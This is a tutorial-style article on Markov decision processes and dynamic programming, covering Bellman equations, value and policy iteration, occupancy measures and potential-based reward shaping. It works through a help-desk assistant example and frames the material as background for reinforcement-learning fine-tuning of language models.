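# Markov decision processes and dynamic programming as the basis of reinforcement learning for model alignment

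## What is a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the process is in some state, and an agent (the person, thermostat or program making the choices) picks an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The goal is to choose actions that maximise the total reward on average. Dynamic programming computes the best behaviour when the probabilities are known. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses trial and error to improve behaviour when they are unknown.

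Reinforcement learning is now used to train language models. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue text plausibly but isn't especially good at answering questions or following instructions. Further training after this stage is called fine-tuning. In the form relevant here, developers collect prompts (questions, instructions, coding problems), have the model write responses, score each response, and adjust the network so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters, or from an automatic check such as a test suite for code. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning a cornerstone of this work.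 A response can contain thousands of pieces, each chosen by the model, but often a single score arrives after the last one. Working out which of those choices to make more likely is a problem about sequences of actions with delayed rewards, and the MDP is the standard way to describe such problems.

### Origins

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced a forerunner of the MDP in game theory. A later study, *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, describes Shapley's set-up: several players choose actions at the same time, and the current state and their joint choice determine the probabilities of the next state. With only one player, this set-up is an MDP.

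Richard Bellman came to the subject from planning problems. His *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) set out a general theory of multi-stage decisions, intended for uses ranging from production lines to scheduling patients at a clinic. *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), a short paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, studied how the best attainable total behaves as the number of stages grows, motivated by the repair of a factory machine.

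The first relevant book is *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960), which grew out of a doctoral thesis at MIT. Howard (2002) later explained that its examples were artificial because the real application, a policy for mailing catalogues at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, was proprietary. The Sears model had about 50 states and one transition per season. The reward was the marginal profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues, and the transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's mailing records. The best policy gave up some expected immediate return for better state transitions later, and was predicted to raise profitability by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year.

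### The parts of the model

An MDP consists of the following.

- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states $s$ in which the process can be.
- $\mathcal{A}$, the set of actions $a$ open to the agent.
- $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the transition probability: the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each pair $(s,a)$ these numbers sum to 1.
- $r(s,a)$, the reward that the agent receives at once for taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the reward is itself random, $r(s,a)$ stands for its mean.
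- $\rho(s)$, the initial distribution: the probability that the process starts in state $s$.
- A horizon $H$ or a discount factor $\gamma$, which settles how far ahead rewards count.

One run of the process from start to finish is an episode. With a horizon $H$, every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps and the agent adds up the rewards without weighting them. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain, so Chen and colleagues index policies and values by step number in this setting.

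A discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, lets the process run forever while keeping the total reward finite. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so if no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

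In a mixed setup that is also common, an episode ends when the process reaches a final state, and rewards are not discounted. The example below uses this setup.

### The help-desk example

Suppose a help-desk assistant handles one request at a time, and each request is either vague or clear. The assistant can answer it or ask the user a question about it.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
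|---|---|---|---|
| vague | answer | 4 on average | the episode ends |
| vague | ask | −1 | clear with probability 0.8, still vague with probability 0.2 |
| clear | answer | 9 | the episode ends |
| clear | ask | −1 | still clear |

The 4 is an average because answering a vague request means guessing what the user meant, and some guesses are wrong. The −1 stands for the user's time and patience. Every episode starts with a vague request, so $\rho(\text{vague}) = 1$, and there is no discount unless stated otherwise.

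In one possible episode, the assistant asks a question, the request becomes clear, and the assistant answers, so the rewards add up to $-1 + 9 = 8$. In another, the first question fails and the second succeeds, which gives $-1 - 1 + 9 = 7$. In a third, the first question fails and the assistant answers anyway, which gives $-1 + 4 = 3$ on average. A discount factor of 0.9 would lower the first total to $-1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 7.1$ and the second to $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 9 = 5.39$. Delay would then reduce the total both by adding the penalty for another question and by shrinking the 9.

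An assistant that only asked questions would receive −1 at every step forever, so its undiscounted total reward would fall without limit. Anyone who drops the discount therefore has to check whether episodes end.

Chen and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. This loses no generality in their setting, where every process runs either for a fixed number of steps or forever, because adding the same number to every reward does not change which policy is best. In the help-desk example, the length of an episode depends on the actions, so adding a constant can change the best policy. Adding 1 to every reward in the table, for instance, would remove the penalty for asking questions. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy in either case.

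### Between a chain and a plan

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. If it always picks the same action in a given state, that action has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Bellman began his 1954 paper by treating a policy as a complete sequence of decisions, then argued that a rule for choosing the present decision from the present state is enough.

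Once the policy is fixed, no choice remains. The probability of going from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and the states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Take an assistant that tosses a fair coin between answering and asking whenever a request is vague. From "vague", its episodes end at the next step with probability 0.5, move to "clear" with probability 0.4 and stay at "vague" with probability 0.1. An observer who saw only the states could not tell the agent's coin from the user's unpredictability. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, describe an MDP as a controlled Markov chain, and the control consists in choosing which chain to run.

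When every transition probability is 0 or 1, a Markov decision process becomes a deterministic planning problem, such as finding the shortest route on a map. If a question always cleared up a vague request, the assistant could plan in advance to ask and then answer, without checking the state in between. If the question succeeds with probability 0.8, that plan answers a request that is still vague one time in five, while a policy can check the state and ask again. Bellman counted deterministic processes as a special case of stochastic ones, but he saw a large practical difference between them. One can at least try to list and compare whole sequences of decisions in a deterministic process, but he thought this "virtually impossible" in a stochastic one.

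Control engineers usually write the next state as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t$, a deterministic rule plus a random disturbance. They also tend to minimise costs, whereas reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards. Vernade and colleagues point out that the underlying problem is the same, because a cost is a negative reward.

### Return, value and advantage

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with discounts where they apply:

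$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The totals of 8, 7 and 3 above are returns with $\gamma = 1$. A return belongs to one episode and contains all its luck. To judge a policy one averages the luck out, and the value function does this for each starting state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all episodes that can arise when the agent draws its actions from $\pi$ and the process draws its next states from $P$. Averaging $V^\pi(s)$ over the starting state gives a single number for the whole policy, $\sum_s \rho(s) V^\pi(s)$. With a fixed horizon, the sum of rewards runs from the present step to step $H$.

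The Q-function fixes the first action as well, whether or not the policy would have taken it, and leaves the rest to the policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

Averaging the Q-function over the policy's own choice of first action recovers the value, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$. The difference between the two is the advantage,

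$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Because $V^\pi$ is itself the policy's average of $Q^\pi$, the advantages in any state average to zero under the policy: $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a) = 0$. No policy can be better than its own average everywhere.

Take the laziest policy at the help desk, which answers every request at once. Its values are $V(\text{vague}) = 4$ and $V(\text{clear}) = 9$. Now let the assistant ask one question about a vague request and then go back to answering at once. With probability 0.8 the return is 8, and with probability 0.2 it is 3 on average, so

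$$Q(\text{vague}, \text{ask}) = 0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 3 = 7.$$

The advantage of asking is therefore $7 - 4 = 3$. For a clear request, asking has a Q-value of $-1 + 9 = 8$ and an advantage of $-1$, because the question brings no benefit.

All these numbers are for the lazy policy. A different policy has different values, so the same action in the same state can have a different advantage. The advantage of 3 means that asking one question is better than asking none if the policy then answers immediately. This doesn't identify the best policy, which may also act differently after a failed question. Dynamic programming can find that policy.

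### The Markov property

The definition of $P(s' \mid s,a)$ contains an assumption that is easy to read past. The probabilities of the next state depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. In symbols, for every history that can occur,

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s' \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This is the Markov property, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. The expected reward has to satisfy the same condition, and here it does so by definition, since $r(s,a)$ has no other arguments. The past can still matter a great deal, but only through its effect on the present state. The property restricts the process but not the agent, which may use its whole history. However, Chen and colleagues note that in the discounted setting with unchanging probabilities, policies that depend only on the current state are typically enough.

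Whether the Markov property holds depends on how we define the state. Suppose that users at the help desk lose patience, so that a first question clears up a vague request with probability 0.8 but any later question does so with probability only 0.3. An episode that has just begun and one in which the assistant has already asked once without success are both in the state "vague", but $P(\text{clear} \mid \text{vague}, \text{ask})$ would have to be 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the property fails. Splitting the state into "vague, nothing asked yet" and "vague, already asked" restores it without any change in how the users behave.

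Bellman did the same in his 1957 paper for a machine with $k$ possible sources of failure. The chance that a given source causes a breakdown depends on how many items the machine has made. A state that recorded only "running" or "broken" would omit this, so he defined the state as the list $(n_1, n_2, \dots, n_k)$, where $n_i$ is the number of items made since the $i$-th source was last examined. This list keeps only the part of the machine's history that affects the next breakdown.

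When no good summary of the past comes to mind, the state can be the entire history, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$. After action $a_t$, the next state is $h_t$ with $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ appended. Since $h_t$ already contains all earlier histories, conditioning on them adds no information, so the Markov property holds for any process.

Using full histories as states makes the state space very large. With two possible observations and two actions per step, and no early endings, there are $2 \times 4^{10}$ different histories after ten steps, about 2.1 million, and each further step multiplies the number by four. Bellman's summary is also large, with a million states for three sources of failure and counts from 0 to 99. With full histories, moreover, no state can recur within an episode, because the history only gets longer. An agent that learns about each state separately would then have almost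 nothing to learn from, and would need a way to apply experience from one history to similar ones.

For a language model, the natural state is the text so far. It contains what the model has read and written but not the user's unstated wishes, and such hidden facts complicate matters once users and tools start to reply.

### The one-step case

If every episode lasts a single step, the MDP is a contextual bandit. The process draws a state $s$, usually called the context in this setting, from $\rho$. The agent draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and receives the reward $r(s,a)$. The episode then ends, so the transition probabilities don't matter. The Q-function equals the reward for every policy, $Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a)$, and the value is the average reward under the policy, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$. If there is only one possible context, the MDP is an ordinary multi-armed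 bandit.

The help desk becomes a contextual bandit if requests arrive either vague or clear and the assistant may not ask questions. The assistant then answers each request, receiving an average reward of 4 for a vague one and a reward of 9 for a clear one, and no choice affects any later one. Whether a problem is a bandit or a longer process can also depend on what counts as an action. A written answer is one action if it is treated as a whole, but hundreds of actions if each word is treated as a separate choice.

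## How does dynamic programming find the best policy?

The lazy help-desk policy was easy to evaluate because all its episodes last one step. A policy that keeps asking until the request is clear can produce episodes of any length, so it is impossible to list them all and average their returns. Dynamic programming instead finds the average by using the relationship between states: a state's value equals the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes.

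### The Bellman equation for a fixed policy

The return of an episode consists of the first reward and everything after it:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\big(r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big).$$

The bracket is the return of an episode that starts in $s_1$. By the Markov property, its average is $V^\pi(s_1)$, however the process came to be in $s_1$. Averaging over the first action and the next state gives the Bellman equation for the policy $\pi$:

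$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The value is zero after an episode ends because no more rewards follow.

Take the coin-tossing assistant again, and suppose it always answers clear requests. Then $V(\text{clear}) = 9$, and without a discount

$$V(\text{vague}) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times \big(-1 + 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2\, V(\text{vague})\big) = 5.1 + 0.1\, V(\text{vague}),$$

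so $V(\text{vague}) = 5.1/0.9 \approx 5.67$. One equation with one unknown has replaced an average over infinitely many possible episodes.

With $S$ states, there are $S$ linear equations in $S$ unknowns. The solution is $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$, where $r_\pi$ lists the policy's average reward in each state and $P_\pi$ is the matrix of its transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that this inverse exists for every policy when $\gamma < 1$.

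### The principle of optimality

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value that any policy attains in state $s$. Bellman's principle of optimality is that, whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions of a policy that attains this value must form an optimal policy for the resulting state. Otherwise, replacing them with better ones would raise the total value. The replacement changes nothing else, because the first reward is already fixed and the future depends on the past only through the present state.

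It follows that the best policy only has to choose the first action well and then continue optimally. This gives the Bellman optimality equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The expression in brackets is now $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Anyone who knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without further planning by taking an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. Chen and colleagues note that a finite MDP with a discount or a fixed horizon has at least one deterministic policy that is best in every state.

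The maximum makes the equation nonlinear, so it can no longer be solved as a linear system. Three standard methods solve it when $P$ and $r$ are known: working backwards or iterating on the values, repeatedly improving a policy, and linear programming.

### Backward induction

If an episode has a fixed horizon, dynamic programming works backward from the last step. Nothing follows that step, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. Dynamic programming then uses the values at the last step to choose the best action at the step before, and so on back to the start.

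Suppose the help desk must close a request after a fixed number of steps, and an unanswered request earns nothing further. With one step left, answering a vague request earns 4 and asking earns −1, so the assistant answers. With two steps left, asking earns

$$-1 + 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 4 = 7.0,$$

where the 9 and the 4 are the values just found for the last step. The table continues the calculation.

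| Steps left | Answer a vague request | Ask about a vague request | Best value, vague | Best value, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 9 |

For a vague request, the best action is to ask at every step before the last and to answer at the last step, so the best policy here depends on the time as well as the state.

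Backward induction takes far less computation than trying every policy, even in this small problem. With two actions in each of two states, there are four deterministic ways to act at each step, and so $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies for a ten-step episode. Backward induction finds the best of them with 40 small calculations, one for each combination of step, state and action.

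### Value iteration

Without a fixed horizon there is no last step to start from. Value iteration starts from a guess $V_0$ and applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation over and over:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big].$$

A sweep updates every state once in this way. If the guess is zero everywhere, $V_k$ is the best value with $k$ steps left, so the table above also shows the first four sweeps of value iteration. The value of the vague state goes from 4 to 7.0, 7.6 and 7.72, then to 7.744, and approaches 7.75. This limit solves $V = -1 + 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2\,V$, the Bellman equation of the policy that asks until the request is clear and then answers. The distance from the limit is 3.75 after the first sweep, and each later sweep reduces it to a fifth, because the old estimate of the vague state matters only when a question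 fails, which happens one time in five. The action that looks best is already correct after the second sweep, well before the value settles.

With a discount factor below 1, value iteration converges in every finite MDP from every starting guess. In the proof, a sweep is an operator $T$ that turns one list of values $V$ into another, $TV$. The distance between two lists $U$ and $V$ is their largest difference in any state, $\|U - V\| = \max_s |U(s) - V(s)|$.

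The proof needs one fact about maxima: two functions $f$ and $g$ of the action satisfy $|\max_a f(a) - \max_a g(a)| \le \max_a |f(a) - g(a)|$. To see why, let $a^\circ$ be the action at which $f$ is highest. Then $\max_a f(a) - \max_a g(a) \le f(a^\circ) - g(a^\circ)$, since $g(a^\circ)$ cannot exceed the maximum of $g$. Swapping $f$ and $g$ gives the other direction. Now apply this to the two brackets being maximised in state $s$. The rewards cancel, which leaves

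$$|TU(s) - TV(s)| \;\le\; \max_a\, \gamma\, \Big|\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(U(s') - V(s')\big)\Big| \;\le\; \gamma\, \|U - V\|.$$

The last step holds because an average of differences cannot be larger than the largest difference. This bound holds in every state, so $\|TU - TV\| \le \gamma\,\|U - V\|$. Each sweep therefore shrinks the distance between any two lists of values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, which makes $T$ a contraction.

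The optimality equation then has only one solution. Two solutions at distance $d$ would stay where they are under $T$, so that $d \le \gamma d$ and hence $d = 0$. Taking $V^*$ as one of the two lists also gives the speed of convergence, $\|V_k - V^*\| \le \gamma^k\, \|V_0 - V^*\|$. From this Chen and colleagues deduce that an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{\|V_0 - V^*\|}{\varepsilon}$$

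sweeps (they state it for Q-functions). The number of states does not appear in this formula. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a starting error of 100 and a target of 0.01, about 920 sweeps are enough, whether the problem has ten states or ten million, although each sweep costs more in the larger problem.

In practice $V^*$ is unknown, so one has to judge the remaining error from how much the last sweep changed the values. Because the update is a contraction, the error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change to any value in that sweep. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that factor is 99, so a sweep that changes no value by more than 0.01 may still leave an error as large as 0.99.

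### Policy iteration

Policy iteration starts from any policy and improves it directly by alternating two steps. In policy evaluation, it solves the Bellman equation for the current policy to find its values. In policy improvement, it switches each state's action to one with the highest Q-value under that policy.

In the help desk example, policy iteration starts with the lazy policy, whose values and Q-values are already known. For a vague request, asking has a Q-value of 7 and answering has a Q-value of 4, so the policy switches to asking. For a clear request, answering is still better, so the policy keeps it. Evaluating the new policy gives $V(\text{vague}) = 7.75$. The Q-values of answering a vague request and asking about a clear one are still 4 and 8, so no switch would improve the policy and the algorithm stops. It has found the exact optimum after one change, whereas value iteration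 only approaches 7.75.

It is not obvious that the switches are safe. The Q-value of 7 was computed on the assumption that the assistant asks once and then goes back to its lazy ways, but the new policy asks again after a failed question. The policy improvement argument shows that this can't hurt. Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one, with $Q^\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state. Then, writing $s'$ for the next state,

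$$V^\pi(s) \;\le\; r(s,\pi'(s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] \;\le\; r(s,\pi'(s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s', \pi'(s'))\big] \;\le\; \dots$$

Each further inequality replaces one more action of the old policy with an action of the new one. After $k$ replacements, the right-hand side is the expected reward of following $\pi'$ for $k$ steps plus $\gamma^k$ times a value under the old policy. The second term goes to zero as $k$ grows, leaving $V^{\pi'}(s)$. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one in every state. If it is no better in any state, then $V^\pi(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a)$ everywhere. This is the optimality equation, so $\pi$ was already optimal.

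There are finitely many deterministic policies ($A^S$ for $A$ actions and $S$ states), and each round of policy iteration before the last improves the value of at least one state. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy and must stop at an optimal one. The bound of $A^S$ rounds is very loose. Chen and colleagues give policy iteration the same guarantee as value iteration, that each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Each round takes more computation than in value iteration because it includes a full evaluation of the current policy.

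### Convergence without a discount

The contraction proof fails at $\gamma = 1$, yet both algorithms solved the help desk problem without a discount. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17*, the operators may not be contractions in undiscounted problems, but it still helps that they are monotone, meaning that raising the values going into a sweep never lowers the values coming out.

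In the help desk example, the penalty of 1 for each question takes the place of the discount. Suppose value iteration starts with an estimate of 100 for a clear request, which is far too high. Answering earns 9, but asking appears to earn $-1 + 100 = 99$, because the request will still be clear and its estimated value is 100. The estimate therefore falls to 99 after the first sweep and 98 after the second, and it reaches 9 after 91 sweeps. The total penalty for never finishing has no limit, so a plan that relies on rewards it keeps postponing must eventually look worse than answering.

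Problems in which the agent tries to reach an end state at the lowest expected cost are called stochastic shortest path problems. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis extended the theory of these problems to costs that can be positive or negative. The theory usually assumes that some policy reaches the end with probability 1 from every state, and that every policy that fails to do so has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. The help desk example meets both conditions. Policy iteration must also start from a policy that reaches the end. An assistant that always asks never does, and its Bellman equation for a clear request, $V = -1 + V$, has no solution.

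If asking questions carried no penalty, the second condition would fail. The optimality equation for a clear request would become $V = \max(9, V)$, which every number from 9 upwards satisfies. Value iteration started from 100 would stay at 100. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, study problems in which the process can cycle through the same states with no penalty or even with a net reward. They find that value and policy iteration may then miss the optimum, and that the best policy may never finish.

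### How the discount changes the best policy

Adding a discount guarantees convergence, so it can look like a technical convenience, but it also changes which policy is best. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the policy that asks until the request is clear has the value

$$V(\text{vague}) = \frac{-1 + 7.2\,\gamma}{1 - 0.2\,\gamma}.$$

This is 7.75 for $\gamma = 1$, about 6.68 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 2.89 for $\gamma = 0.5$. Answering at once earns 4 for any discount factor, because the reward comes immediately. The two values are equal when $-1 + 7.2\gamma = 4 - 0.8\gamma$, which gives $\gamma = 5/8 = 0.625$. Below that, the best policy is to answer every vague request at once, even though some guesses will be wrong.

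The transition probabilities and rewards in this calculation are the same as before, so the discount factor is part of the objective the designer sets. It can also represent the chance that an episode ends early. Multiplying later rewards by $\gamma$ at each step has the same effect on expected returns as a probability of $1 - \gamma$, after each step, that the episode ends with no further reward. If 40 per cent of users gave up after each question, an undiscounted assistant would face the same choice as one with $\gamma = 0.6$ and would do best to answer immediately. But if users stay, a designer who picks 0.6 only to speed up the computation gets an assistant that guesses when it should ask a question.

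### Occupancy measures and linear programming

Instead of following values backwards, one can count how often a policy does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Chen and colleagues multiply this by $1 - \gamma$, so that the numbers sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. Each visit to $(s,a)$ earns $r(s,a)$, so the policy's expected return is

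$$\sum_s \rho(s)\, V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The policy that asks until the request is clear needs $1/0.8 = 1.25$ questions on average and then answers once. Its average return is $1.25 \times (-1) + 1 \times 9 = 7.75$, which matches the result from the Bellman equation.

The formula is linear in the occupancy measure, so doubling the number of visits to a pair doubles its contribution. But the return isn't linear in the policy. The coin-tossing assistant's policy is halfway between the lazy policy and the best one, but its value of 5.67 is below the midpoint of their values, 5.875. The assistant tosses the coin again at every vague state, which doesn't average the two policies' occupancy measures. To average them and reach the midpoint, it would have to toss the coin once at the start of the episode and then stick with the chosen policy.

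Which occupancy measures are possible? The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \mu(s',a'), \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0.$$

For $\gamma < 1$, every $\mu$ that satisfies these conditions belongs to some policy, given by $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')$ in the states the policy visits and by any choice of $\pi$ in the others. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, and general-purpose solvers can solve it.

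In the undiscounted help desk, let $y$ be the expected number of questions about vague requests and $w$ the number of questions about clear ones, both finite. The conditions fix the rest. Clear requests receive $0.8y$ answers and vague ones $1 - 0.8y$, so the return is

$$4(1 - 0.8y) - y + 9 \times 0.8y - w = 4 + 3y - w.$$

The best choice is $w = 0$ and the largest $y$ for which $1 - 0.8y \ge 0$, which is $y = 1.25$. The return is again 7.75. This optimum is at a corner of the allowed region, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. If a linear function has a maximum here, it always reaches it at a corner. A penalty for leaving a reference model is not linear, so it can make a random policy the best one.

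Occupancy measures can also be used to bound how much errors in the reward affect the return. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the entries of $\mu^\pi$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if every reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the return of every policy is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same bound holds for the best return. For $\gamma = 0.99$, errors of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. Chen and colleagues derive the same bound from the matrix form of the Bellman equation.

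### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate progress so that an agent gets feedback before the end of a task. These added rewards can completely change which policy is best, though some are harmless.

One idea for the help desk is a flat bonus of 5 per question, since asking is what the lazy assistant fails to do. Another is to attach a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state and to add the difference

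$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward of every transition from $s$ to $s'$. Let the potential be 5 for a clear request and 0 for a vague one and for the end of the episode. Without a discount, the rewards are as follows.

| State and action | Original reward | With the potential | With the flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| vague, answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| vague, ask | −1 | 4 if the request becomes clear, otherwise −1 | 4 |
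| clear, answer | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| clear, ask | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Under the flat bonus, each question earns a net 4. A hundred questions earn 400, and no answer is worth more than 9, so the best policy is to ask forever. A discount doesn't reliably prevent this, because with $\gamma = 0.9$, endless asking is worth $4/(1 - 0.9) = 40$. With the potential, the assistant receives 5 when the request becomes clear and loses 5 when it answers. An episode with one successful question therefore earns $4 + 4 = 8$, the same as without a bonus, and endless asking still loses 1 per question.

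The potential works in every MDP because the additions telescope. Over a whole episode they come to

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. With $\gamma < 1$, the last term disappears because $\gamma^t$ goes to zero. Without a discount, the episode must end and the potential of the end state must be zero. Every policy's value and Q-values in state $s$ then fall by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of policies and the advantages don't change.

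Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), along with a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may lead to a worse policy. *Reward Shaping*, course notes from 2025, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and points out that shaping of this kind also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters for learners that never quite reach the optimum.

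The converse means that the best policy can change in some MDP, but it may stay the same in a particular task. For example, a flat bonus of 0.5 per question would leave the best help-desk policy unchanged, because each question would still have a negative reward overall. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing, for each task, all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

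The theorem also covers adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a discounted process that never ends, because the constant is then a potential difference with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. If episodes can end, the end state needs a potential of zero, so the potential difference on the last transition no longer equals $c$.

Randløv and Alstrøm used a reward like the flat bonus in an experiment where an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. A potential based on the distance to the goal would have cancelled that reward on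 the other half of the lap.

Klassen also suggests that the most helpful potential is an approximation to $V^*$. With $\Phi = V^*$, the help-desk potentials are 7.75 and 9. The average shaped reward is then 0 for asking about a vague request and for answering a clear one, −3.75 for answering a vague request, and −1 for asking about a clear one. The best action in each state earns 0 and every mistake earns a negative reward immediately, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act optimally. However, a designer who already knew $V^*$ would not need the agent to learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential, so the potential is in effect a first guess at the values.

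If the potential is the value function of some policy $\pi$, the average shaped reward is $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s)$, which is the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$. Combined with the occupancy measure, this gives the difference in return between any other policy $\pi'$ and $\pi$:

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\big(V^{\pi'}(s) - V^\pi(s)\big) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi'}(s,a)\, A^\pi(s,a).$$

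The return of $4 + 3y - w$ found above is an example of this, since the lazy policy's advantage for asking is 3 when the request is vague and −1 when it is clear. A policy improves on $\pi$ to the extent that, in the states it visits, it takes actions with a positive advantage under $\pi$.

### Where exact methods fail

A sweep of value iteration computes a value for each of the $S \times A$ state-action pairs by summing over up to $S$ next states. This takes about $S^2 A$ multiplications, or $SAk$ if no action can lead to more than $k$ different states. Each round of policy iteration requires solving $S$ linear equations, which takes on the order of $S^3$ operations by the standard method. Vernade and colleagues describe the amount of computation in finite problems as polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. This is manageable when the number of states is moderate.

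The number of states is usually large, because a state tends to combine several variables. A modern computer would sweep quickly through the million states of Bellman's factory machine with three sources of failure. With ten sources, the machine has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ states, and a single sweep at a billion states per second would take more than 3,000 years. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Vernade and colleagues note that it also affects continuous problems, because if a designer divides a $d$-dimensional space into a fine grid, the computation required grows exponentially with $d$. A faster computer doesn't help much, since one extra variable with 100 possible values cancels a hundredfold increase in speed.

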